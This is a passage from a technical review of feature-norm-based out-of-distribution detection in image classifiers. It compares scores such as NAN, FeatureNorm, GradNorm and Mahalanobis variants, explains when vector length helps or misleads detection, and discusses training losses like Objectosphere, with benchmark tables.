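The L1 norm is the number of active coordinates times their average size, so an OOD image with many weak activations can have the same norm as an ID image with fewer, stronger ones. Suppose an ID image activates 100 coordinates with an average of 0.6, and an OOD image activates 150 with an average of 0.4. Both have an L1 norm of 60, so the norm cannot separate them, but their NANs are 0.6 and 0.4.

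The way this network was trained may also have contributed to the failure. Park and colleagues used a supervised contrastive loss, which compares vectors by cosine similarity and so does not directly reward length. Huang and colleagues' 74.7% came from a standard ImageNet classifier. The two studies also used different architectures, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difference is due to the loss.

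NAN was weakest on textures, with an AUROC of 88.1% compared with 97.0% for SSD. Park and colleagues explain that NAN is a form of classifier confidence, and a classifier can be overconfident about images far from anything in its training data. Distance scores handle such images better, which is a good reason to combine the two. The combined score is the distance divided by NAN, so an image looks more suspicious if it is far from the training features or if its active coordinates are weak. The combinations outperformed their components on both datasets, though on CIFAR-10 the gain over nearest-neighbour distance alone was only 0.3 points of AUROC.

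NAN can also be combined with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values before scoring. NAN with ReAct and SSD reached 94.61% on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 24.57%.

Since NAN needs no labels, Park and colleagues also applied it to an ImageNet network trained by self-supervised learning, where it reached 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for nearest-neighbour distance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they varied the width of the last layer from 8 to 4,096 coordinates. NAN tended to do better with wider layers, and the plain norm was more sensitive to width than NAN was.

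### Choosing an earlier block

The penultimate layer may not be the best place to measure the norm. A convolutional network consists of a series of blocks, each with one or more convolutional layers. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) noticed that OOD images strongly activated the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ID and OOD images were much easier to tell apart in the block before it.

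Their score, FeatureNorm, takes the feature map from one block. This map has M channels, each a grid of responses z_i(w, h) at horizontal position w and vertical position h. The score first calculates an L2 norm for each channel, ignoring negative responses, and then averages over the channels:

a_i = √( Σ_w Σ_h max(z_i(w, h), 0)² )

FeatureNorm = (1/M) Σ_i a_i

The detector outputs one number per image and flags images with low values. Yu and colleagues need to choose a block without seeing any OOD images, so they make substitutes by cutting each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. The shuffled image keeps much of the original's local detail but no longer shows a whole object.

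For each block, they then divide the FeatureNorm of each original training image by that of its shuffled copy, and average these ratios to get the NormRatio. For example, a FeatureNorm of 12 for an original and 10 for its copy would give a ratio of 1.2. The detector uses the block with the highest NormRatio.

In the supplement to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, the last block of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has a NormRatio of 0.97, so shuffled images produced slightly larger norms than real ones. The block before it has the highest ratio, 1.11. The last block was best for two of the three ImageNet networks, VGG16 and MobileNetV3.

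The choice of substitute has a limited effect. In a Wide ResNet, seven of the eight kinds tested pointed to the same block, including flipped images and random noise, though the noise results varied a lot between runs. Blurred images pointed to a much earlier block, because blurring removes the fine detail that early blocks respond to.

The next table compares FeatureNorm with energy, using the same definition of FPR95 as Park and colleagues.

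| Network | Training data | FeatureNorm, AUROC | FeatureNorm, FPR95 | Energy, AUROC | Energy, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 25.7 | 94.1 | 29.7 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 13.5 | 92.0 | 28.7 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 39.3 | 91.7 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 91.6 | 35.5 | 86.2 | 58.4 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet-1K | 94.1 | 27.6 | 88.1 | 53.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet-1K | 90.3 | 35.6 | 87.5 | 61.6 |

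FeatureNorm had the lower FPR95 on all six networks. But on the ResNet-50, energy combined with ReAct did better, with an AUROC of 93.0% and an FPR95 of 31.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the position of batch normalisation, which comes after the convolution in a standard ResNet block. Batch normalisation rescales responses using averages from ID images, which can exaggerate the responses to OOD images. When they moved it before the convolution in the ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 94.4% to 95.9%. They did not repeat the change on the ResNet-50, so the evidence for their explanation on that network is indirect.

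The averages also combine very different results on individual OOD datasets. On the ResNet-18, FeatureNorm reached 98.7% on house numbers but only 84.6% on Places365 scenes, where energy reached 90.3%. House numbers are visually simple, and Yu and colleagues found that they produced low norms in every block except the last. Complex images produced high norms in early blocks regardless of their content. An intermediate norm therefore partly measures how much detail an image contains, and low-quality ID images can also get low scores.

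The selected norm can also improve other scores. Yu and colleagues calculated the logits with the selected block's norm in place of the last block's. On the ResNet-18, this raised the energy score's AUROC from 94.1% to 96.7%, higher than that of FeatureNorm alone. The direction of the final feature vector evidently contains information that the intermediate norm lacks.

Their account of the last block is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' 92.4% for the plain norm, which also came from the end of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different OOD collections and defined the norm differently, but the disagreement still suggests that designers should check the norm on the network they are using instead of assuming that an architecture will behave as it did elsewhere.

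### The maximum logit as norm times cosine

Some widely used scores contain the norm as a hidden factor. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* proposed the maximum logit for large problems in 2019, since the number of classes affects softmax probabilities but not logits. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) did not separate the logit into parts. Without biases, and with class weight vectors of equal length, the maximum logit is proportional to

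‖h‖ · max_c cos θ_c

where θ_c is the angle between h and the weight vector of class c. The first factor is the norm, and the second measures how closely h points towards some class.

Zhang and Xiang tested the two factors separately on CIFAR-100, with six OOD datasets. The cosine alone had an AUROC of 81.8%, the norm alone 56.9%, and the maximum logit 81.0%, so multiplying the cosine by the norm made detection slightly worse. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes dropping the norm and replaces each class's weight vector with the average feature vector of its training images.

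Zhang and Xiang keep the norm but reduce its influence. Their score, Decoupling MaxLogit (DML), first rescales both factors using their totals on ID data, and then adds them instead of multiplying:

DML = λ · max_c cos θ_c + ‖h‖

The weight λ in DML is chosen by testing the score on random noise. On CIFAR-100, DML reached an AUROC of 82.3%, half a point above the cosine alone. In a network trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult images, the norm alone reached only 43.9%, which is worse than guessing. Adding it to the cosine still raised the AUROC from 81.5% to 83.1%. A poor score can help in this way if it is right about images that the better score gets wrong.

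On an ImageNet ResNet-50 the gain was also small, from 86.6% for the maximum logit to 87.3% for DML. These results apply to networks with an ordinary final layer. When Zhang and Xiang trained a network to classify by cosine similarity, with an extra loss that pulls each class's features together, the norm alone reached 89.9% on CIFAR-100 and the cosine alone reached 77.4%. The norm was therefore of little use in the first experiment because of how the network was trained.

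### GradNorm

GradNorm, the score proposed by Huang and colleagues, is related to feature vectors, though its definition doesn't make this obvious. It starts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the uniform distribution and the softmax output for an image. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in this divergence's gradient with respect to the final layer's weights.

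The calculation simplifies. With C classes, the gradient for the logit of class c is p_c − 1/C. The weight connecting coordinate j to class c multiplies h_j, so its gradient is h_j (p_c − 1/C). Summing the absolute values over all weights gives

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|

The first factor is the L1 norm of the feature vector. The second is zero when all classes are equally likely and largest when one class has all the probability. Neither factor requires calculating a gradient.

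For the earlier two-class example, h = (4, 3) has an L1 norm of 7 and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The second factor is 0.46, so GradNorm is about 3.2. Doubling h doubles the L1 norm to 14 and raises the second factor to 0.76, so GradNorm rises to about 10.7. The greater length increases the score both directly, through the L1 norm, and indirectly, by making the prediction more confident.

Huang and colleagues measured each factor on the 101-layer ImageNet network:

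| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the features | 74.65 | 71.00 |
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | 81.66 | 73.18 |
| GradNorm, the product of the two | 86.31 | 54.70 |
| Energy | 82.74 | 71.03 |

GradNorm's product was clearly better than either factor alone, so here the norm added information that the probabilities did not contain. Zhang and Xiang found the opposite for the maximum logit on CIFAR-100. In a separate comparison of model sizes, GradNorm was less accurate in larger networks, with an AUROC of 84.6% for a 101-layer network and 78.9% for one of the same depth but three times as wide.

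GradNorm worked less well on smaller datasets. Zhang and Xiang measured 52.8% on CIFAR-100, and Yu and colleagues measured 46.4% and 66.8% on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the second factor cannot exceed 2(1 − 1/C). If a network is highly confident about nearly every image, this factor hardly varies, and GradNorm ranks images almost entirely by their L1 norm. That would fit the CIFAR-100 result, where the feature norm alone also performed close to chance. Zhang and Xiang's modified training, which improved the norm, raised GradNorm to 90.8%.

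### Norm and similarity in contrastive learning

CSI, the method of Tack and colleagues, uses the norm in networks trained without class labels. Its basic score takes the vector z(x) that the network produces for an image and compares it with the stored vectors of the training images x_m:

S(x) = max_m cos(z(x), z(x_m)) · ‖z(x)‖

The score is high when an image's vector z is long and points in nearly the same direction as the vector of some training image. The vector z is the output of an extra layer added for contrastive learning, not the penultimate feature vector of a classifier.

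To test the two factors, Tack and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the others as OOD. For CIFAR-100 they used its 20 broader categories as classes. The training also taught the network to distinguish images from rotated copies. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the classes, in per cent:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 90.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
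| Norm alone | 92.7 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Product | 93.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 |

The norm outperformed the other factor on all three datasets, and their product outperformed both. Although the training data had only one class, contrastive learning still trained the network to distinguish individual images. The result therefore agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that any task that separates training images can produce a norm gap.

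The complete CSI method adds terms based on the rotated copies and reached an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10. Storing every training vector would take a lot of memory for a large dataset, but Tack and colleagues found that they could store cluster centres instead. With 1% as many centres as training images, the AUROC was still 94.2%.

Other researchers have combined the norm with different measures of distance. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, pair it with the Mahalanobis distance in networks trained with a cosine-based loss. Zhu and He give the norm and several angles to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained to separate ID from OOD images. Their AUROCs were above 97% in every test on the CIFAR datasets, but they trained the classifier with resized Tiny ImageNet images as examples of OOD data,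 and that collection was also one of the test sets. Their results are therefore not comparable with those of scores that use no OOD images in advance.

### Where norm-based scores rank now

In recent comparisons, the leading post-hoc scores usually ignore the norm or remove it. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares scores on 44 ImageNet models with many architectures and training methods. Its own score divides each feature vector by its norm before calculating the Mahalanobis distance. This score had the lowest false positive rate on 30 models, and a variant was best on six more. Removing the norm cannot fully explain this result, because the score also consistently beat nearest-neighbour distance, which uses normalised features too.

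Comparisons of detection scores often omit the plain norm and NAN. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applies 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. The scores include the maximum logit, energy and GradNorm, but not the plain norm or NAN. The evidence for NAN's lead on ImageNet therefore still comes largely from Park and colleagues' 2023 experiments with a single architecture.

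Researchers designed most norm-based scores for convolutional networks, but current benchmarks also include other architectures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) follows the OpenOOD benchmark for ResNets, then adds two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Vision transformers usually have no ReLU at the end, so their feature vectors contain negative values and NAN's count of active coordinates loses its original meaning. In some of them, OOD images even have larger norms than ID images.

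*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that some scores can transfer poorly to a transformer. On Swin-T, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 82.5%. ASH, which removes small feature values and adjusts the rest, had 45.4%, and SCALE, which stretches the feature vector by an amount that depends on its largest values, had 71.1%. Neither is a norm score, but both depend on the sizes of individual features, as NAN does. The paper's new score had the lowest average false positive rate, 39.2%, followed by a normalised Mahalanobis score with 43.5%.

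A direct recent test of FeatureNorm comes from *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026). It concerns images that contain foreign marks, such as ink or a colour chart, instead of new classes. The marks either resembled the part of the image on which the classifier relied or looked different from it. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Score | Ink, similar | Ink, different | Colour chart, similar | Colour chart, different |
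|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureNorm | 82.5 | 56.2 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 83.7 | 62.1 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 85.3 | 64.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |

The local outlier factor compares how densely training features surround an image with how densely they surround its neighbours. Both distance-based scores beat FeatureNorm in all four tests, narrowly for ink that looked similar to the relevant part of the image and by a wide margin for colour charts. FeatureNorm's AUROC fell by 26 points when the ink looked different, although such ink might seem easier to notice. The norm measures how strongly the network's existing features respond, so it may barely change if those features do not pick up a mark.

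## When the norm fails or points the wrong way

Norm-based detection relies on unfamiliar images having shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. In many recent networks, ordinary photographs of unknown objects do not have shorter vectors, and textures, high-contrast noise and deliberately altered images may not either. Vector length can also distort scores not designed to measure it, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

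### Natural images with longer vectors

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compared feature norms in a range of ImageNet classifiers, using OOD images from NINCO, a collection of natural photographs cleaned to exclude ImageNet classes. The NINCO images often had longer feature vectors than the ImageNet images. On a network where that happens, a detector that flags short vectors as OOD will, more often than not, rank a NINCO image as less likely to be OOD than an ImageNet image.

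The pattern appeared in networks with and without pretraining on larger image collections, so exposure to extra classes cannot fully explain it. Müller and Hein think earlier studies found shorter OOD vectors mostly because they used simple networks and trained them for a very long time. They suggest that norm-based scores such as NAN, which averages the active coordinates, may need special training to work.

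They don't explain why the OOD vectors are longer. One possible reason is that vector length differs between the known classes. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, norms varied strongly between classes and within them. An OOD image that resembles a class with long vectors could then have a longer vector than most ID images. Cross-entropy permits such differences because vectors whose direction favors their own class by a wide margin can be shorter and still produce the same confidence.

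The architecture does not determine how norms behave either. Müller and Hein compared four ViT-B16 networks that had been trained differently. Norms varied widely in three of them and very little in the fourth, which was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. One of the other three, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg network and differed only in the learning rate and augmentation used in its final training. Augreg2 classified ImageNet slightly more accurately than the augreg network, but its norms varied far more.

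*DAVIS* (2026) still reports the usual direction, with the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations higher for ID than for OOD images in most feature dimensions. Neither result is universal, so a detector's designer has to check the direction on the network in use.

### How a short vector can look familiar

The Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector to a class mean also depends on the vector's length. If h = r u, where r is the norm and u the direction, the squared distance to a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is

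d² = r² uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2r uᵀΣ⁻¹μ + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

If u is nearly orthogonal to every class mean under Σ⁻¹, the middle term is close to zero, and the distance falls steadily as the vector gets shorter. At length zero it equals μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, the distance from the origin to the class mean.

In a feature space with many dimensions, the origin need not be far from every class. Suppose feature vectors have 1,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the class mean is 20 units from the origin. A typical image of the class differs slightly from the mean in every coordinate, so its squared distance from the mean is about 1,000, and about 95% of the class falls below 1,075. The origin's squared distance from the mean is only 20² = 400, so a vector of zeros looks more typical of the class than most of its members do.

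Suppose an OOD vector has length 30 and is at right angles to the mean. Its squared distance is 900 + 400 = 1,300, and the detector flags it. If the vector were half as long, its squared distance would be 225 + 400 = 625, and the detector would accept it.

Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B feature vectors of the NINCO images, which are OOD, by a constant and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as in-distribution at the original vector length, none at twice that length, and all of them at about half. It still accepted all of them when the constant was zero, which turned every NINCO vector into a vector of zeros.

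Real images can produce this failure without artificial scaling. Black or single-colour images often activate a network only weakly. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it accepted more than 10% of those images. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 of the 17 with a ConvNeXtV2 network, on 10 with SwinV2 and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with captions. A score that flags short vectors should do well on such images, even in networks where it would fail on NINCO.

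Feature normalisation removes the dependence on length. In the example, ID vectors are typically about 37 long, the square root of 1,000 + 400. Giving every vector the same length is roughly equivalent to stretching the OOD vector to 37, where its squared distance is about 1,800. The detector then flags it whatever its original length.

Normalisation can also make the spread of different classes more similar. This helps because the Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which fits poorly if some classes are much more spread out than others. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of single classes differed from the shared ones. In SwinV2-B, normalisation cut this measure from 0.26 to 0.12. In the augreg network, it was already 0.05 and did not change.

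The table gives the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. All the networks are ImageNet classifiers. The average covers five OOD collections, including NINCO.

| Network | Five collections, raw | Five collections, normalised | NINCO, raw | NINCO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B16, pretrained | 39.8 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
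| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained | 25.0 | 21.0 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

Normalisation improved the average result on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose norms already varied little. The third was the ResNet-50 in the table, where normalisation still helped on NINCO. The failures on simple synthetic images disappeared in all three networks listed above. On eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation reduced the average share of OOD images that were accepted from 52.5% to 44.1%.

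These results show that raw Mahalanobis distance handles length badly. They are weaker evidence about whether length contains useful information, because the distance doesn't use length as a separate signal.

### Inputs far from the training data

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the feature vector by the same number. Each linear layer scales its output along with its input, and so does each ReLU, because multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

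Consider a small network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two layers:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₁ = max(0, a₂), h₂ = max(0, a₁ + a₂)

A familiar input (2, 1) gives a = (1, 3) and h = (3, 4), with a norm of 5. An unfamiliar input (1, −1) gives a = (2, 0) and h = (0, 2), with a norm of 2. A detector that flags norms below 4 classifies both correctly. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by ten gives (10, −10), which is further from the familiar input. But its feature vector is h = (0, 20), with a norm of 20, four times that of the familiar input, so the detector accepts it.

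Real networks have biases, and batch normalisation adds further shifts. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a mild condition on the network's weights, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α.

The proof relies on a ReLU network dividing the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line from the origin cannot leave one and later return, and beyond some point it must stay in a single region. From there on, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to α, and the constants matter less and less. The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear function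 in any region.

The theorem concerns confidence, but it also implies that the feature norm grows without limit. If the norm were bounded, the logits would be too, and no probability could approach 1. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers clipped the values to that range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

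The experiment recorded only confidence, so it is indirect evidence about norms. Its apparent conflict with Müller and Hein's finding that noise tends to produce short vectors could be due to the strength of the noise. Scaling noise and then clipping it pushes many pixels to black or white, which leaves far more contrast than the original noise had.

### Textures

When Park and colleagues tested NAN on ImageNet, it did worst on the OOD collection of textures, such as woven cloth and cracked paint. Its AUROC there was about nine points below that of SSD, a clustering score. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, NAN accepted 43.5% of the textures, compared with 11.6% for SSD. NAN outperformed SSD on the other three collections, with an AUROC of 96.9% against 94.1% on photographs of plants and a larger lead on both collections of scenes.

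Results for other scores fit Park and colleagues' explanation that NAN, like other forms of classifier confidence, can be overconfident about such images. Energy and the maximum softmax probability, which also depend on the classifier's confidence, reached 88.9% and 84.9% on textures, while three distance-based scores reached 94.2% to 97.0%.

But the softmax probability did about as well on textures as on the scenes, where it reached 84.6% and 84.3%, so textures were not unusually hard for every confidence score. Much of the gap comes from how well distance works on textures.

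An unfamiliar image may produce a large norm because a convolutional network averages each channel over the whole image. A small patch of fur on a dog triggers a fur detector in a few places, but a close-up of a furry fabric could trigger it everywhere and produce a large average. The feature vector could then be long even though its combination of features matches no known class. A distance score can detect that mismatch, but the norm can't because it measures only the vector's length.

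### Blur, contrast and deliberate changes

An average pixel value is usually subtracted from images before they enter a network, so changing the contrast around that average scales the input. In a network without biases, halving the contrast would halve the feature norm and leave the predicted class unchanged. Real networks have biases, so this holds only approximately. Even so, a hazy photograph of a known object should tend to have a smaller norm and look less familiar, while a high-contrast photograph of an unknown object should tend to look more familiar. Single-colour images, which have no contrast, have short feature vectors, which fits this reasoning.

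Most measurements of how blur affects feature norms come from face recognition. *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.584 between the strength of motion blur and the norm of whole-face features, and −0.456 for features of separate parts of the face. As more of the face was missing, the whole-face norm also fell, but the norm for separate parts stayed about the same. *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning* (2020) found that low-quality images had both smaller norms and lower classification accuracy in three applications.

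Whether this counts as a failure depends on the detector's purpose. A short vector for a blurred photo of a dog is a useful warning if the detector is meant to reject images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. It is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find new classes, because the classifier was already trained on dogs.

Deliberate changes can have the opposite effect. Hein and colleagues made limited changes to noise images to raise a network's confidence, and the results still looked like noise to a person. On a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 82.7% for ordinary noise to 3.5% for the altered noise, so the network was more confident about nearly all the altered images than about real ones. Training the network to stay uncertain about such images raised the AUROC for altered noise to 99.9%. The same training helped much less against altered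 versions of real test images, where the AUROC was only 51.2%, close to chance.

The attack on noise images targeted the network's confidence, which can rise through a change in the feature vector's direction as well as its norm, so the attack doesn't show how much the norm changed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own norm score, since unrecognisable or altered images can strongly activate a network's filters. Without special training, neither confidence nor the norm is a reliable defence against someone trying to fool the detector.

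### Discarding the norm or keeping it separate

Some researchers have responded to these problems by discarding the norm and scoring an image only by the direction of its feature vector. Others combine the norm with a measure of direction or distance, so that the score doesn't depend on either one alone.

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) argue for discarding the norm. A normalising flow is an invertible network that estimates how densely the training data fill each region of a space. Cook and colleagues trained one on the feature vectors of an existing classifier and flagged images in regions of low density. With raw vectors, a perfect picture of a cat could be flagged just because its vector was exceptionally long. They link a vector's direction to what the image shows and its length to the classifier's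 confidence, and they argue that a detector should judge content separately from confidence.

They tested the flow with and without feature normalisation. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the maximum softmax probability for comparison.

| Classifier | OOD images | Flow, raw | Flow, normalised | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 85.6 | 96.5 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
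| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | 87.0 | 98.2 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 49.8 | 81.8 | 88.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Scenes (SUN) | 60.2 | 78.6 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Scenes (Places) | 58.9 | 72.5 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 87.9 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.9 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Scenes (SUN) | 82.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
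| Swin-T, ImageNet | Scenes (Places) | 79.6 | 77.0 | 80.3 |

Normalisation helped in eight of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. Both exceptions were scene images tested on Swin-T. For the ResNet-50, even the normalised flow did worse than the softmax probability on three of the four collections, so a good result on textures doesn't carry over to every kind of OOD image.

The density of a normalised vector was also correlated with its original norm. Long vectors tended to point in typical directions, so discarding the norm may lose less information than expected. However, the flow did better on textures when vectors of the same class pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.72 across 80 ImageNet classifiers.

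A detector can also discard only part of the norm. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) replace each vector z with z/‖z‖^β before calculating the distance, which changes its norm to ‖z‖^(1−β). β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 scales it to length 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 16 and 4 become 4 and 2, so the longer vector is twice as long as the shorter one instead of four times as long.

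The best β varied widely with the network and the OOD images. Janiak and colleagues choose it without OOD data, based on how many directions the ID features vary in locally and how their variation within classes is distributed. Over 12 vision transformers, the detector accepted 37.2% of OOD images with raw vectors, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β. These average differences are small, but some networks showed larger ones. For one pretrained vision transformer, full normalisation raised the share accepted from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β gave 35.8%. Removing the norm completely is therefore a good default for this score but not always the best choice.

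The best evidence for keeping the norm as a separate signal comes from Park and colleagues, who combined NAN with distance scores. Besides the gains on ImageNet, this helped when they trained a network on a single class without labels and treated all other classes as OOD. Adding NAN to SSD raised the AUROC from 91.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 88.7% on the broader categories of CIFAR-100. Zhu and He also keep the norm separate from their measures of angle, arguing that no single measure works well with many classes. *BootOOD* (2025) treats the norm as a class-independent measure of confidence and trains a separate part of the network to predict it.

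The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Müller and Hein, and Cook and colleagues, show that vector length can make a distance or density score less reliable when the score mixes length with direction. Park and colleagues show that length can help when a detector measures it separately and ID vectors have stronger active coordinates. But their combinations used ResNets, and many newer networks have the reversed norm gap, so a term that rewards long vectors would make detection worse in those networks.

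A designer who cannot test a network on realistic OOD images therefore has good reason to discard the norm. Images made from training data, such as Yu and colleagues' shuffled pictures, are an imperfect substitute because they lack whole objects, whereas the images that most clearly reverse the norm gap are clean photographs of real objects.

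## Training methods that widen or narrow the norm gap

The choice of training loss can change a network's norm gap. Some losses use auxiliary outliers to set the length of feature vectors directly. Others remove length from the loss by rescaling every vector to the same length during training, which can widen the norm gap between the original vectors. The training sets in this section have classes of roughly equal size. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

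### Setting the norms directly

Dhamija and colleagues' Objectosphere loss builds on their Entropic Open-Set loss, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers, as outlier exposure does. If the final layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero makes all the logits zero, so the class probabilities are exactly equal. Outliers therefore tend to get short feature vectors, but the Entropic Open-Set loss doesn't require this. With two classes whose weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature vector (3, 3) also gives equal probabilities, although its norm is 4.24.

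The second step adds a term that depends on the norm of the feature vector h:

L = L_E + λ · max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)² for an ID image

L = L_E + λ · ‖h‖² for an auxiliary outlier

L_E is the entropic loss, ξ is the target minimum norm for ID images and λ is a weight. Suppose ξ is 10 and λ is 0.1. An ID image with a norm of 7 adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss, and one with a norm of 12 adds nothing. An outlier with the feature vector (3, 3) adds 0.1 × (3² + 3²) = 1.8. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, without biases, the loss for an outlier now has only one minimum, at the zero vector.

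They trained their small digit classifier with handwritten letters as outliers and tested it on Devanagari characters. The last column gives the percentage of digits that the network both accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the Devanagari characters.

| Training loss | Mean norm, digits | Mean norm, Devanagari | Digits accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.9 | 32.3 | 7.8 |
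| Entropic Open-Set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 95.8 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 96.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the entropic loss, which has no term for the feature norm. It raised the ratio of the two mean norms from about 3 to 33, and Objectosphere raised it only slightly further, to 35. With some random starting weights, the entropic loss matched or outperformed Objectosphere.

Dhamija and colleagues found the norm more useful in a harder test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, drawing outliers from half of CIFAR-100's broader categories and OOD test images from the other half. When the network accepted 1% of the OOD images, it accepted and correctly classified 23.4% of ID images after ordinary training, 35.0% with the entropic loss and 36.0% with Objectosphere. Multiplying Objectosphere's softmax probability by the feature norm raised this to 43.3%, so the norm added information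 missing from the probability.

### When outliers resemble the training classes

The benefit depends heavily on which outliers the designer chooses. In the digit experiments, training with letters also protected the network against CIFAR images, but training with CIFAR images did not protect it against letters. Letters look much more like digits than CIFAR images do. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that difficult outliers are the useful ones.

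On larger datasets, where outliers can closely resemble the training classes, a loss that shortens the outliers' feature vectors can also shorten those of similar known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found this failure in tests on ImageNet and call it magnitude collapse. One of their ImageNet splits divides the breeds of hunting dog between known classes and outliers. The two groups share many features, so the network can't easily suppress its response to one without weakening its response to the other.

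The collapse affected both Objectosphere and outlier exposure, and could make them perform worse than ordinary training. Classes with shorter vectors also had lower accuracy, so detection became uneven across the known classes. The damage was greater with scores that use the norm. Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend giving the outliers their own output class, which avoided the collapse and needed no tuning. Tests on small datasets had not revealed the collapse, because the outliers there were less similar to the known classes.

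An earlier study of the same ImageNet splits, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable to the entropic loss, which improved almost all of the detection scores tried. However, most methods worked well on new images of the outlier classes used in training but poorly on other unknown classes. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from recognising particular outliers, which helps little if a designer can't predict what unfamiliar images will turn up.

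### Normalising in training but not in scoring

Feature normalisation offers a way to change the norm gap without auxiliary outliers. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, replace the feature vector h during training with

h_train = h / (τ‖h‖)

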